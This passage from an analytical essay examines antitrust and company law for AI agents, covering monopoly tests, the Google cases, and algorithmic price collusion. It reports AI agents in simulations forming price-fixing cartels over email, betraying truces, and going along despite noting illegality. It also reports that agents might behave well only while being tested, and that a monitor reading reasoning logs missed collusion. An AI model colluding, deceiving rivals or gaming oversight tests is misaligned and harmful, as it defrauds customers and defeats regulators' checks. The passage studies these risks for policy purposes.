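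The method misleads when the price is already high. A monopolist raises its price until many customers are about to leave, so at that price even poor substitutes look close. Economists have long criticized the cellophane decision for this reason. AI agents also complicate the method. A garage whose agent compares 200 sellers can switch more easily, which widens the market. But if a dealer's agent quotes every garage a different price, the dealer can single out garages with nowhere else to go and charge them more, and each such group may be a market of its own.

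The court then works out the company's share of the market. Hand thought that 90% was enough for a monopoly, that 60% or 64% was doubtful and that 33% was certainly too little. American courts today rarely find monopoly power when a company has less than half the market. Even a high share proves little if newcomers can enter easily, so plaintiffs also have to show barriers to entry, such as patents, very large start-up costs or customers who cannot switch.

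Economists can also measure power over price directly with the Lerner index, which is the gap between price and marginal cost (the cost of supplying one more unit) as a fraction of the price:

L = (P − MC) / P

For the water pump, L = (100 − 70) / 100 = 0.30. Under perfect competition the price equals marginal cost, so the index is zero. For a company that sets its price to maximise profit, the index also equals one divided by the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage of sales lost when the price rises by 1%. If the dealer sets its price this way, it would lose about 3.3% of its sales after a 1% increase.

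A high index does not prove a monopoly, because the $30 margin may only just cover the rent and salaries. Software that is expensive to write but costs almost nothing to copy can have an index close to 1 while its maker loses money.

### Power that is bought

A company can also grow by buying its rivals, and anyone challenging the purchase does not have to prove that the company behaved badly. Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids mergers whose effect "may be" to lessen competition substantially. Authorities usually review large mergers in advance, because separating two companies afterwards is difficult.

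Antitrust agencies measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of every company's market share. In a market with shares of 40%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 5%, the index is 1,600 + 625 + 400 + 100 + 25 = 2,750. If the largest company buys the smallest, their combined share of 45% adds 2,025 to the index instead of the 1,625 they added separately, so the index rises by 400 points to 3,150. The increase is always twice the product of the two companies' shares, in this case 2 × 40 × 5 = 400.

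Under the federal *Merger Guidelines* of 2023, which the Trump administration's enforcers kept in February 2025, a merger is presumptively unlawful if it raises the index by more than 100 points and either leaves the index above 1,800 or creates a company with more than 30% of the market. This merger is presumptively unlawful on both grounds, though the companies could still try to show that it would do no harm. The guidelines do not bind courts, but judges often follow them.

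If the 40% company had won over all the small one's customers with better service, the index would have risen by the same 400 points and nobody would have broken the law. The law is stricter about the purchase because no customer chose it. AI agents could arrange purchases like this cheaply and often. The parties to a deal generally have to notify the authorities in advance only if it is worth more than about $130 million, so an agent that bought one small dealer a week might never have to file. The guidelines let the agencies judge a series of acquisitions as a whole, but the agencies have to notice the series first.

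### United States v. Google

The largest current case concerns Google, which won the search market fairly and then, according to the trial court, kept its position unfairly. Vaheesan (2026) writes in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* that Google captured the market by making a superior tool. This is a significant concession because he works for the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government.

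In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google "is a monopolist, and it has acted as one". Google had paid Apple, Mozilla, Samsung and others more than $26 billion in 2021 alone to make it the default search engine. Mehta found that the agreements were exclusive in practice and covered about half of American searches. Competitors lost those users and, with them, search data they needed to improve.

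The remedies of September 2025 were milder than the government wanted. Google did not have to sell its Chrome browser, as Bloomberg reported in *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026). According to PPC Land, Google must follow conduct restrictions and share some search data with qualified competitors for six years. It may still pay to be the default but may not make exclusive deals. The restrictions also cover some of its generative AI products.

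Both sides have appealed. Google argues that it won "fair and square" and that Apple and Mozilla "sensibly chose" the best search engine (MediaPost, *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*). By October it was arguing that competition on the merits never violates antitrust law (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). This is roughly right as a statement of law, but it assumes that paying to be the exclusive default counts as competition on the merits, which is the question in dispute. If phone makers would have picked Google anyway, it is hard to see why exclusivity was worth so much.

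The government wants the appeals court to order that a ban on the payments be reconsidered. Its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026) argues that Mehta never decided whether effective relief required a ban. The states add that without a ban, Google is "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. The two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The appeal is still undecided.

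A second federal judge, Leonie Brinkema, found that Google also had illegal monopolies in advertising technology. The government asked her to make Google sell its ad exchange and the software that publishers use to sell advertising space. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) reports that in September 2026 she ordered only changes in conduct. Google has now lost two monopoly cases without having to sell anything, which suggests that courts find it much easier to rule a monopoly unlawful than to break it up.

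### Is power won by merit legitimate?

Google's defence relies on a moral argument as well as a legal one. The argument has four premises:

1. Customers freely chose the company because its product was better or cheaper.
2. Its rivals lost nothing they had a right to, because nobody is entitled to customers.
3. Rivals can win the customers back by offering something better.
4. Companies would compete less hard if the law took away what the winners had won.

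If all four claims hold, the company's power is legitimate for as long as the company keeps it the same way it gained it. The argument is persuasive for human businesses, but the claims about free choice and about rivals winning customers back need re-examining when an AI agent wins the customers.

Courts have never required a company to deserve its abilities, which weakens the objection that an agent's skill isn't merit if it comes from computing power, copying or privileged data. Paying for more computing power is much like building a bigger factory, and customers benefit from both. Copying is newer, because a brilliant human negotiator can handle only one call at a time, while a company can run a thousand copies of a good agent. Customers still get better service, so this should count as merit too, and rivals can often license the same model.

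Privileged data is a different kind of advantage. The European Commission investigated Amazon for using confidential data about independent sellers on its marketplace to guide its own retail business, and in 2022 Amazon promised to stop. Those sellers had to hand over the data to reach Amazon's customers. If the parts dealer's agent outbids rivals because a marketplace leaks their prices to it, it succeeds through access to those prices rather than better service.

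Customers' choices may also be weaker evidence when software makes them, since a garage's purchasing agent might favour the dealer because of a partnership the garage doesn't know about.

The hardest question is whether rivals can catch up. *Trinko* defended monopoly prices as a temporary reward, and that defence weakens if the reward is permanent. Stucke and Ezrachi, in *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, describe how a lead can reinforce itself, as more users produce more data, which improves the product and attracts more users. But Agranat and Gal (2025), in *Fueling Concentration*, doubt that data is still such a strong barrier. Newcomers can buy it, use public sources or generate synthetic data, and beyond some point more data adds little. The paper cites the Chinese company DeepSeek as a sign that a capable model needs less data than people had assumed.

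The premise about incentives still holds, but it applies to people. If a court might break up the company, the agent's deployer and the model's developer might invest less, but an agent told to maximise profit does not reduce its effort.

### Whether antitrust's assumptions still hold

Crane (2024), in *Antitrust After the Coming Wave*, an article in the *New York University Law Review*, makes a much broader argument. Daniel Crane, a law professor at the University of Michigan, thinks that AI and related technologies will undermine four assumptions behind antitrust:

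1. Competitive markets are the best way to find out what customers want and which producers are efficient. AI systems may learn both directly.
2. Companies need competition to make them serve the public. A regulator could instead inspect the objective that a company has given its AI and require a better one.
3. An economy does not have to end up in the hands of a few giants. AI systems may keep improving as they grow, and a system that learns to write insurance might go on to prevent fires and then build houses.
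4. Courts can catch anticompetitive conduct. An AI system may exclude rivals without anyone intending it or being able to explain it.

His example of the last problem is an ice cream machine on a beach. Its owner tells the AI to maximise profit but never to charge less than marginal cost. The machine learns to cut its price almost to marginal cost whenever another vendor turns up, and soon the other vendors stay away. This is not predatory pricing under American law, which requires a price below cost and a realistic prospect of recovering the losses later.

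The example reveals a gap in the law, but AI did not create it, because a human vendor could lawfully do the same thing. Crane mentions a 2002 proposal by the economist Aaron Edlin that would deal with both cases. If a newcomer charged 20% less than an established monopolist, the monopolist would have to freeze its prices for 12 to 18 months. A court could apply that rule without knowing anyone's intent or costs.

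Crane goes too far when he extends the point to every method of exclusion. An exclusive contract has the same effect on rivals' supplies whether a human or a machine thought of it. His claim that an AI's goals are easy to read also conflicts with Hadfield and Koh's argument, and the written objective a regulator approves might reveal little about the agent's actual goals.

His prediction about size is harder to dismiss. Crane concedes that people made similar predictions in the 1890s and again in the mid-twentieth century, and that courts were right to reject them. He thinks this time is different because breaking up an AI giant would sacrifice more efficiency than voters would accept. One reason for doubt is the cost of running agents. Crane expects marginal costs to vanish, but the French competition authority found that this cost rises with use and can far exceed the cost of training.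 It cites research showing that an agent's task can consume up to 1,000 times as much text as an ordinary one.

Crane expects antitrust to last another generation or more, with merger control lasting longest because a merger requires a decision that authorities can block. But he points out that section 2 cannot reach a company so far ahead that it never needs to exclude anyone. Such a company passes Grinnell's test, whatever one thinks of its power.

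### Agents that buy for many people

An agent could also gain power over markets by shopping for many people at once. Agranat and Gal start from the fact that a consumer who lets an agent buy for them also gives it the power to take their business elsewhere. A large retailer can ignore one shopper's threat to leave, but an agent that buys for millions can demand a discount, even if they all want different things. Better prices attract more users, who add to the agent's bargaining power, and smaller agents fall behind even if their technology is just as good.

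Market shares can miss this. In one of Agranat and Gal's examples, an agent represents 25% of the retailer Target's customers. That share is far too small for a monopoly case, but losing a quarter of its customers would seriously hurt Target. In another example, the agent acts for 20% of flashlight buyers, 15% of tomato buyers and 10% of mug buyers. No single share looks worrying, but a shop that sells all three products has to consider them together. And if the agent did reach a monopoly share by getting its users better deals, it would have an excellent defence under *Grinnell*.

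Agranat and Gal also report the economist Joseph Harrington's objection that condemning agents for growing makes little sense when growth is how they help their users. Pooled buying can also offset the power of a dominant seller, as farmers' cooperatives have done for more than a century. But a cooperative belongs to its members, while the company behind an agent could keep the discount or take a commission from Target for steering shoppers there. Agranat and Gal want regulators to consider preventing any one agent from pooling too much purchasing power, though they admit that separating the pooling from the useful parts of the service may be hard.

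Much depends on how easily users can leave. In *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, Colville (2026) reports that all the major AI companies have released personal agents since the middle of 2026, and that several tie them closely to their other products. He counts 29 Google products that the company's assistant can draw on. A user who leaves may have to teach a new agent years of preferences, and that agent may have worse access to her email and calendar.

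### The agent's power and the developer's

The most thorough official study of competition between these companies, the French Autorité de la concurrence's *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026), found that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84% of the global AI agent market in May 2026. If the sector were legally a single market, its concentration index would be at least 2,352 (the figure for three equal shares of 28%), well above the American threshold of 1,800.

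The full French text, *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (Autorité de la concurrence, 2026), calls this number a share of the "sector" and attributes it to the research firm Sensor Tower, citing a press article. The authority counts products such as ChatGPT in general, and much of their use is conversation. Agents that complete purchases were not yet available in France. The three companies also compete with each other, so they are not a monopoly, and the press article's headline said that ChatGPT had just lost its majority of the market for the first time.

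The authority's analysis is more informative than the percentage. It found that entering the business is easier than training a model, because a newcomer can rent someone else's. Growing is much harder, because established companies can build their agents into phones, browsers and office software, they have data that others cannot match, and running agents for many users is expensive. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic both became leaders without controlling the whole supply chain. The authority recommended using existing law fully before writing new rules, watching big technology companies' investments in rival developers, and letting users move their data between agents. It avoided prejudging any future case.

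These findings concern the power of developers, which is separate from the power that an agent gains for its deployer. If the parts dealer's agent runs on Anthropic's model, Anthropic may have power over the dealer, because it can raise its prices or withdraw access, but it does not have the dealer's 70% share of the parts market. The extent of its power over the dealer depends on whether the dealer could move to another developer's model. Luna's shop changed models without trouble, but both models came from Anthropic, so this does not show whether changing developers would be as easy. The main exception is a personal agent run by its own developer, since the same company then controls both the model and the users' pooled purchases.

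### The parts dealer's 70%

If the market is properly defined, a company that wins 70% of it by answering customers faster has grown through a superior product. That growth is lawful in the United States and the EU and legitimate on the merit argument, even if nobody at the company was clever. The merit argument no longer holds if the speed depended on data that rivals had been forced to give up.

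The exclusive contracts, however, may provide the missing evidence of monopoly power. A 70% share might not amount to monopoly power if any rival could license the same model next month and answer just as fast. But rivals also need parts to sell, and by tying up suppliers, the contracts may create a barrier to entry that secures the dealer's position.

The case will probably depend on how many suppliers the exclusive contracts cover, and for how long. If the agent has signed two of the ten manufacturers for a year, rivals can buy from the other eight and the contracts are probably lawful. If it has signed eight for five years, a plaintiff should be able to prove harm at the first step of *Microsoft*. The generic drug maker Mylan faced a similar complaint in the 1990s. According to the Federal Trade Commission, it had obtained exclusive rights to the ingredients for two medicines and then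 raised the medicines' prices enormously. Mylan paid $100 million to settle in 2000.

The dealer could reply that it needs reliable supplies and that manufacturers gave it lower prices in return for certainty. Those are good reasons to promise to buy large quantities, but weaker reasons to forbid a manufacturer to sell to anyone else, particularly if the manufacturer has parts to spare. The dealer should lose on the eight-supplier version of the facts. It might object that no human planned to exclude anybody, but the court would look at effects, and signing eight exclusive contracts is not a historic accident.

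The plaintiff would have an easier case in the EU. A 70% market share creates a presumption of dominance, and the dealer's special responsibility as a dominant firm would count against contracts that deprive rivals of supplies. The dealer could still offer evidence that the contracts were incapable of restricting competition, or that their benefits outweighed the harm.

A court would probably cancel the exclusive terms and let the dealer keep its 70%. It would need to word the order carefully, because an agent that still has to maximise profit might comply by offering manufacturers a large bonus for selling almost nothing to other dealers. That would leave rivals about where they were, and the government fears Google's payments will do the same.

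## Agreement and parallel behaviour

Even if the parts dealer keeps its 70% share, garages can hope that its rivals will undercut it. But in the second stage of the story, the rivals adopt AI agents built on the same underlying model, and prices across the market rise together.

If the dealers agreed to raise prices, they committed one of the most serious offences in antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade. An agreement between competitors to fix prices is illegal whether or not it works, and the people who made it can go to prison for up to ten years. If each dealer watched the others and decided on its own to charge more, none of them committed an offence, even though a garage pays the same for its brake pads either way. Economists call it tacit collusion when rivals keep prices high by watching and responding to each other without an agreement.

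### What counts as an agreement

In *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954), a new cinema in suburban Baltimore asked film distributors for first-run films, and they all refused. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict for the distributors. Parallel behaviour could be evidence of an agreement but was not itself one, and each distributor had commercial reasons to prefer the large downtown cinemas.

*Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) applied the same rule at the start of a lawsuit. Telephone customers complained that the regional phone companies had stayed out of one another's territories. The Court dismissed the case before the customers could demand any documents, because their complaint contained no facts that made an agreement plausible. This is a problem for anyone suing over AI agents, since the best evidence of what the agents did is in the defendants' logs, which a plaintiff usually cannot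 see until a judge lets the case go ahead.

Donald Turner, who later ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, gave the classic defence of the rule in 1962. Two petrol stations on the same road cannot avoid seeing each other's prices. A court that ordered them to ignore those prices when setting their own would be ordering them to behave irrationally.

Plaintiffs therefore look for "plus factors", facts that make an agreement more likely than independent choice. One is conduct that would make no sense for a company acting alone, such as raising prices while demand is falling and its warehouse is full. Another is a series of messages between competitors just before the increase.

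Competitors can conspire without talking to each other. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a Texas cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors, asking them to make other cinemas charge a minimum ticket price. Each copy listed all eight names. The distributors largely complied, and the Court found a conspiracy among them because each knew that the others had received the same request and that the plan required all of them to take part. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. The chain was the hub and its dealings with each distributor were the spokes, but the plaintiff must also prove the rim, which is an understanding among the competitors.

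Using software to carry out an agreement is no defence. David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, pleaded guilty in 2015 to agreeing prices with competitors and writing code to apply the agreed prices.

### Concerted practices in Europe

Article 101 of the EU treaty and the UK's Competition Act 1998 forbid "concerted practices" as well as agreements. The European Court of Justice held in a 1972 case about dyes that companies engage in a concerted practice when they knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation. If one company tells a rival its future prices, and the rival listens and carries on selling, that may be enough. Under American law, a plaintiff would have to show that the two had reached an understanding.

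Under European law, companies may still adapt to what they see competitors doing. In the 1993 wood pulp case, the European Court of Justice held that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if nothing else plausibly explains them.

*Eturas* (2016) is the closest European precedent for a shared pricing agent. The administrator of a Lithuanian travel booking system messaged the travel agencies using it to announce a 3% cap on online discounts, then built the cap into the software. The court held that an agency that knew of the message could be presumed to have joined in unless it had distanced itself, for example by objecting. But a judge could not infer that an agency had read the message merely because the administrator sent it. If an agency's AI agent had read the message but no human had, the case would depend on whether the agent's knowledge counted as the agency's.

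The UK's competition regulator, the CMA, has warned that agents might collude or exchange information even if the humans behind them made no agreement, according to *AI and Consumer Markets*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's account of the CMA's discussion paper. The firm thinks the law on concerted practices could apply when agents share or respond to competitively sensitive information. Such information should not include prices on a public website, which any seller may read and match.

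### How high prices last without an agreement

Suppose that two equal sellers charge the monopoly price and share a profit of 100 per period, so each earns 50. A seller that undercuts takes the whole 100 once. Its rival then cuts prices to cost for good, and neither earns anything again. Whether undercutting pays depends on the discount factor, δ, which is what one unit of profit in the next period is worth to the seller today. It reflects interest and also the chance that the market will have changed by then. Keeping the price high is worth

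50 + 50δ + 50δ² + … = 50 / (1 − δ)

This is at least 100 when δ is at least 0.5. With n equal sellers, each earns 100/n by keeping the price high but can still take 100 by undercutting, so the condition becomes δ ≥ 1 − 1/n. Five sellers need a discount factor of at least 0.8.

Frequent repricing makes the condition easier to meet because the undercutter keeps its advantage for less time. In a fast-changing market, a seller might value profit a year away at only 40% of profit today. If sellers set prices once a year, δ is 0.4, and even two of them cannot keep the price up. If they set prices monthly, δ is the twelfth root of 0.4, or about 0.93, which is enough for 13 sellers. With daily repricing, δ is above 0.997, which is enough for almost 400. The profit at stake in each period also shrinks, but equally on both sides of the comparison.

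These figures exaggerate the danger because they assume that every seller sees every price at once and retaliates without mistakes. They explain only how a high price could last. Competitive prices can last too, and the theory does not predict which a group of sellers will reach. Researchers have had to run the software to find out what it does.

### What pricing agents do in experiments

Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello began the modern debate with *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). They gave two simulated sellers a Q-learning program each. Such a program tries out prices, keeps a score of the profit each one leads to, and gradually settles on the best. Each unit cost 1 to supply. The competitive price, at which neither seller could gain by changing its own price alone, was about 1.47, and a monopolist would have charged about 1.93. The researchers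 measured the outcome with an index:

Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The programs typically reached a Δ between 0.7 and 0.9. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut too, and both then raised their prices again over several rounds. Nobody had programmed them to retaliate. But they needed hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice, far too many for any real shop.

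Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), put GPT-4 agents in the same kind of market and asked them to maximise long-run profit. Prices rose above the competitive level within only a few dozen rounds, without any communication between the agents. Small changes in the wording of the prompt affected how far prices rose.

The results vary widely between models. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, ran 20 markets for each combination of models, each with four sellers and lasting 200 rounds. The agents could see one another's past prices but could not communicate. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05.

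| Sellers in the market | Average price | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 |

The GPT agents scored negative because their prices drifted so far above the monopoly price that they lost customers, not because they competed. Buyers were worse off than they would have been under a cartel. Lee used each company's cheapest model at its lowest reasoning setting, so the ranking may not hold for the most capable models.

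Differences between the sellers' situations can matter as much as the choice of model. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, told agents running on DeepSeek-R1 to maximise profit over either a long or a short horizon. Two long-horizon agents priced 22% above the competitive level. Replacing one with a short-horizon agent cut this to 10%, and giving one agent less data on its competitor's past prices cut it to 7%. Three long-horizon agents, surprisingly, reached 36%, but four reached only 11% and five 3%.

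How a deployer connects the model to the market also affects prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied sellers of identical goods, where the lowest-priced seller gets every customer. Agents that set a price every round after reading the full price history could keep prices high. Agents that received summaries of their own profits, and revised their pricing only every 25 rounds, moved towards the competitive price. An inspector who read only the prompt and the model's name could therefore miss the cause of a high price.

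It is not clear that all of this behaviour is collusion, a term Bichler and colleagues avoid because of its legal meaning. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested whether agents punish a rival that undercuts them. They copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price, and compared the other seller's reaction with what it did in the original. The Q-learning programs retaliated, cutting their own prices by 1.3 times as much. Of nine language-model pricing agents given instructions but no special training, only one retaliated. Many of the others followed fixed habits, such as choosing prices that looked normal in the currency, and most of those that wrote about price wars never started one. Where nobody retaliates, a seller can profit by undercutting, so high prices may collapse once a better agent enters the market, though customers still pay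 them until then.

### Simulated cartels

The agents in those experiments could not talk to each other. When agents can, some propose a cartel. In a 2026 test by Andon Labs, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines for a simulated year and could email each other under pseudonyms (Vending Times, *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition*, 2026). Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks, which cost them $1.50 a bottle, for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14 (Reece 2026, citing TechCrunch).

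According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 noted at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act but later went along with similar schemes. Over the whole test Opus 5 went back on 11 truces, while GPT did so twice and Kimi once. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that an earlier Anthropic model formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of a different simulation. The tendency varies between models, since Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 joined cartels less than the models before it.

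Existing law can deal well with this conduct. If three human shopkeepers had exchanged those emails, they would have broken section 1 when the others accepted Sol's offer, and Sol's one-cent betrayal would have been no defence. A court would still have to attribute the emails to the deployers, which should not be difficult in a civil case, but a criminal conviction would require intent. If the others had refused, there would have been no agreement and therefore no violation of section 1.

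### Are laboratory markets too simple?

A real seller does not know the demand curve. It faces new competitors and changing costs, and its sales staff may object to a price rise. Agents that do well in a small, stable game might achieve much less in a real market.

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a paper by researchers at Mila, IBM and Tara Research, answers that real markets also have features that help sellers coordinate, such as predictable seasons and the same competitors year after year. It adds that simulations are needed because nobody can measure excess profit exactly in a market whose demand is unknown. The second point is sound, but the first answers only part of the objection, because Keppo and colleagues introduced some realistic differences between sellers and most of them lowered prices.

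Evidence from German petrol stations provides a better reply. Assad and colleagues (2024) found that profit margins rose in towns with two competing stations after both adopted pricing software, but not after only one did. The researchers had to infer adoption from sudden changes in how stations set prices, and the programs were not language models. Still, real customers paid more, and tacit collusion would produce this pattern.

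### Pricing software in court

The best-known defendant is RealPage, which makes software for landlords. The Justice Department sued it in 2024, alleging that landlords gave RealPage confidential lease data, which it used to recommend rents to their competitors. Christopher Suarez, a lawyer interviewed in PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Raises Alarm Bells for Antitrust Regulators*, compares this to a hub-and-spoke conspiracy and thinks AI agents that gather pricing information could cause similar problems. In November 2025, without admitting wrongdoing, RealPage agreed to train its models only on data at least a year old and to stop using competing landlords' current confidential data to recommend rents. The drop from 22% to 7% in Keppo and colleagues' experiment gives some support to such remedies.

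The hotel guests in *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025) had a weaker case. Several hotels on the Las Vegas Strip had licensed pricing software from the same company, which is not in itself an agreement among the hotels. By the time the case reached the federal appeals court, the guests had dropped their claim that the hotels conspired with each other, and argued only that the licences themselves restrained trade. The court rejected this argument because the guests did not allege that the software passed one hotel's confidential information to another, and each hotel remained free to ignore the software's recommendations.

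Plaintiffs do better when confidential data is involved. In December 2024 a federal judge in Seattle allowed renters to proceed against several landlords and Yardi, another supplier of rent-setting software. He held that if the renters proved their claim, the arrangement would be illegal without any inquiry into its effects.

State legislatures have gone further. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, forbids using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy. The term covers any method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. The law also forbids pressuring another business to adopt the prices such an algorithm recommends. It makes starting a case easier, because a complaint no longer has to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. The plaintiff must still show that a conspiracy is plausible,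 and later prove it.

New York's law, in force since December 2025, covers only residential rents but goes further in replacing the requirement of an agreement. It treats landlords as having made an unlawful agreement if they knowingly or recklessly set rents using software that collects data from several landlords and recommends prices. RealPage challenged the law in court as a restriction on speech. Connecticut passed restrictions on rent-setting software in November 2025.

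### Copies of one model

If two rival dealers set prices with copies of the same model, a single decision-maker may seem to be choosing both prices, and a conspiracy requires at least two parties. The dealers might cite *Copperweld v. Independence Tube* (1984), in which the Supreme Court held that a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary cannot conspire under section 1 because they have the same interests.

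That argument should fail. The test in *Copperweld* concerns the companies' interests, and two dealers with different owners keep separate profits, however similar their software is. In *American Needle v. NFL* (2010), the Court held that American football teams were capable of conspiring over licensing their logos, even though they acted through a jointly owned company, because each team was an independent centre of decision-making. The dealers are therefore capable of conspiring too, but neither that capacity nor, under *Gibson*, the shared model alone would prove that they did.

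The developer could be a hub if it used one dealer's confidential quotes to advise another, or if it sold the model to every dealer with the promise that prices would rise once they all had it. In the second case, each buyer would be accepting an invitation much like the Texas cinema manager's. A developer that licenses a general-purpose model to thousands of businesses and keeps their data separate has done neither, and it may not know that two of its customers sell brake pads. California's definition of a common pricing algorithm might cover a model that reads competitors' websites, but liability would still require a conspiracy or pressure on another business.

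Copies may also be able to keep prices high without the threat of retaliation. Suppose an agent assumes that its rival, being the same model with the same instructions, will choose the same price it does. It would see no point in undercutting, because it would expect both to charge the high price or both to charge the low one. Such an agent would keep prices high without any agreement, however little it valued future profits.

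No experiment described here shows that copies reason in this way, and the evidence that using the same model raises prices is mixed. Across all of Lee's markets, those with one model were not significantly more collusive than those with several, and the highest profits came from a mixture of Gemini and Claude. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), which let sellers send each other messages, likewise found that mixed groups were not always less prone to collude. Yet Lee's market with one agent from each developer was close to competitive on average. Requiring rivals to use different models might therefore reduce collusion in one market and increase it in another.

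### Certifying agents before they set prices

Contracts and agents' words may not reveal an agreement, so the certification paper, published in August 2026, proposes testing agents before they are allowed to make market decisions. The law would presume that a company using a reasoning agent intends to collude unless the company shows otherwise through the agent's behaviour. This goes well beyond the Delaware draft, which presumes intent only for an agent's own acts and their foreseeable consequences.

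The proposal rests on experiments with a small DeepSeek reasoning model in a market of two sellers. The competitive price was $1.47 and the monopoly price was $1.93. Agents told to maximise profit charged $1.67 on average over 300 rounds. Those also told to avoid collusion charged $1.90 and earned less, so the instruction hurt both sellers and customers. Similar instructions worked better on GPT-5.4.

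In a second experiment, the researchers altered the model's internal activity while it reasoned, pushing it towards competition or collusion. Depending on the push, the sellers captured from 1% to 78% of the extra monopoly profit. Another language model read the sellers' written reasoning and estimated the probability that they were colluding. Its average estimate stayed between 32% and 34% throughout. A court that searched the logs for a plan to collude could therefore easily miss one.

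Designing the full test is left for later, but the paper sets out some conditions:

1. The test scenarios stay secret and change often, so that developers cannot train models to pass them.
2. Examiners judge the agent by its prices and profits. It must price sensibly near the competitive level, because an agent that charges too much and earns little has not passed.
3. The agent faces copies of itself as well as other collusive and competitive opponents.
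4. The certificate covers a fixed prompt template. Extra instructions or further training void it.

An agent might recognise the test and behave well only while it lasts, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did in emissions tests. The paper suggests looking for signs of this inside the model, though it offers no proven method.

Opponents object that certification holds software to a stricter standard than people, who may lawfully follow a competitor's price. According to the paper, the law tolerates tacit collusion among humans only because it is difficult and hard to prove, and AI agents remove the difficulty. This omits Turner's reason, that a judge could not tell sellers what to do instead. Certification has an advantage here, because a developer can change how an agent responds to competitors and then test the result, which is much harder to do with a sales manager.

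Others doubt that the law needs a new regime. *The Meaning of AI and Its Implications for Antitrust Law* (Massarotto, 2026) argues that tacit collusion through algorithms is not new and that current AI does not require antitrust to redefine its core values. There is also little evidence for presuming that agents intend to collude. Tran and Yu's results suggest that many agents charge high prices out of habit, and an agent that competes well in one deployment might fail to do so in another.

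Certifying a whole model for every use would therefore prove little. A certificate for one product and one set-up would be more reliable, but Luna's shop changed models within a few months, and a small business could not easily pay for a new examination after each change. The case for testing is strongest in markets with few sellers, visible prices and agents that reprice without human approval. Regulators could start there without presuming anything about intent.

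### The parts dealers' rising prices

On the facts of the second stage alone, the parts dealer and its rivals have broken no American antitrust law. They use the same model and their prices rose together, but neither fact amounts to an agreement. A federal judge would probably dismiss the garages' complaint under *Twombly*. An EU or UK authority would also need to find some contact between the dealers or their agents, or a pattern of prices that only coordination could plausibly explain. California's law might help a complaint there survive dismissal, but the garages would still have to find evidence of a conspiracy.

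If the agents had exchanged minimum prices, as the vending agents did, the dealers would face a straightforward price-fixing claim. They would also risk liability if their developer had passed quotes between them, or if each had adopted the model on the understanding that the others would do the same and prices would rise.

The dealer's exclusive contracts could also explain the increase. If they forced its rivals to buy parts from more expensive suppliers, the rivals' prices would have risen without any collusion.

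The contracts could also make tacit collusion easier. Suppose a rival has 10% of the market and earns 10 per period while prices stay high. If it could earn 100 by undercutting and taking the whole market for one period, it would hold back only with a discount factor of at least 0.9. If the contracts leave it only enough parts to earn 20, a factor of 0.5 is enough. The garages would then pay a price that no dealer had earned by serving them better, and section 1 would give them no remedy. A court that cancelled the exclusive contracts under section 2 would at least give the rivals enough stock to make a price cut worthwhile.

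## Company law: power held for a purpose and for others

In the third stage of the story, the parts dealer's agent creates 40 subsidiaries and buys shares in a listed rival. Antitrust authorities might object to the purchase if it gave the dealer influence over the rival. Company law addresses two other problems: the agent is spending other people's money, and the new companies may harm people they cannot afford to compensate.

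In large companies, the owners seldom run the business. Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means described this separation in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932) and feared that managers would answer to nobody. The law accepts the arrangement on conditions, most of which assume that the manager is human.

### The conditions on managers' power

The oldest condition is a stated purpose. A nineteenth-century company chartered to build a canal could not lawfully go into banking. Modern Delaware corporations can adopt "any lawful act or activity" as their purpose, and nearly all do, so the condition now restrains charities much more than businesses.

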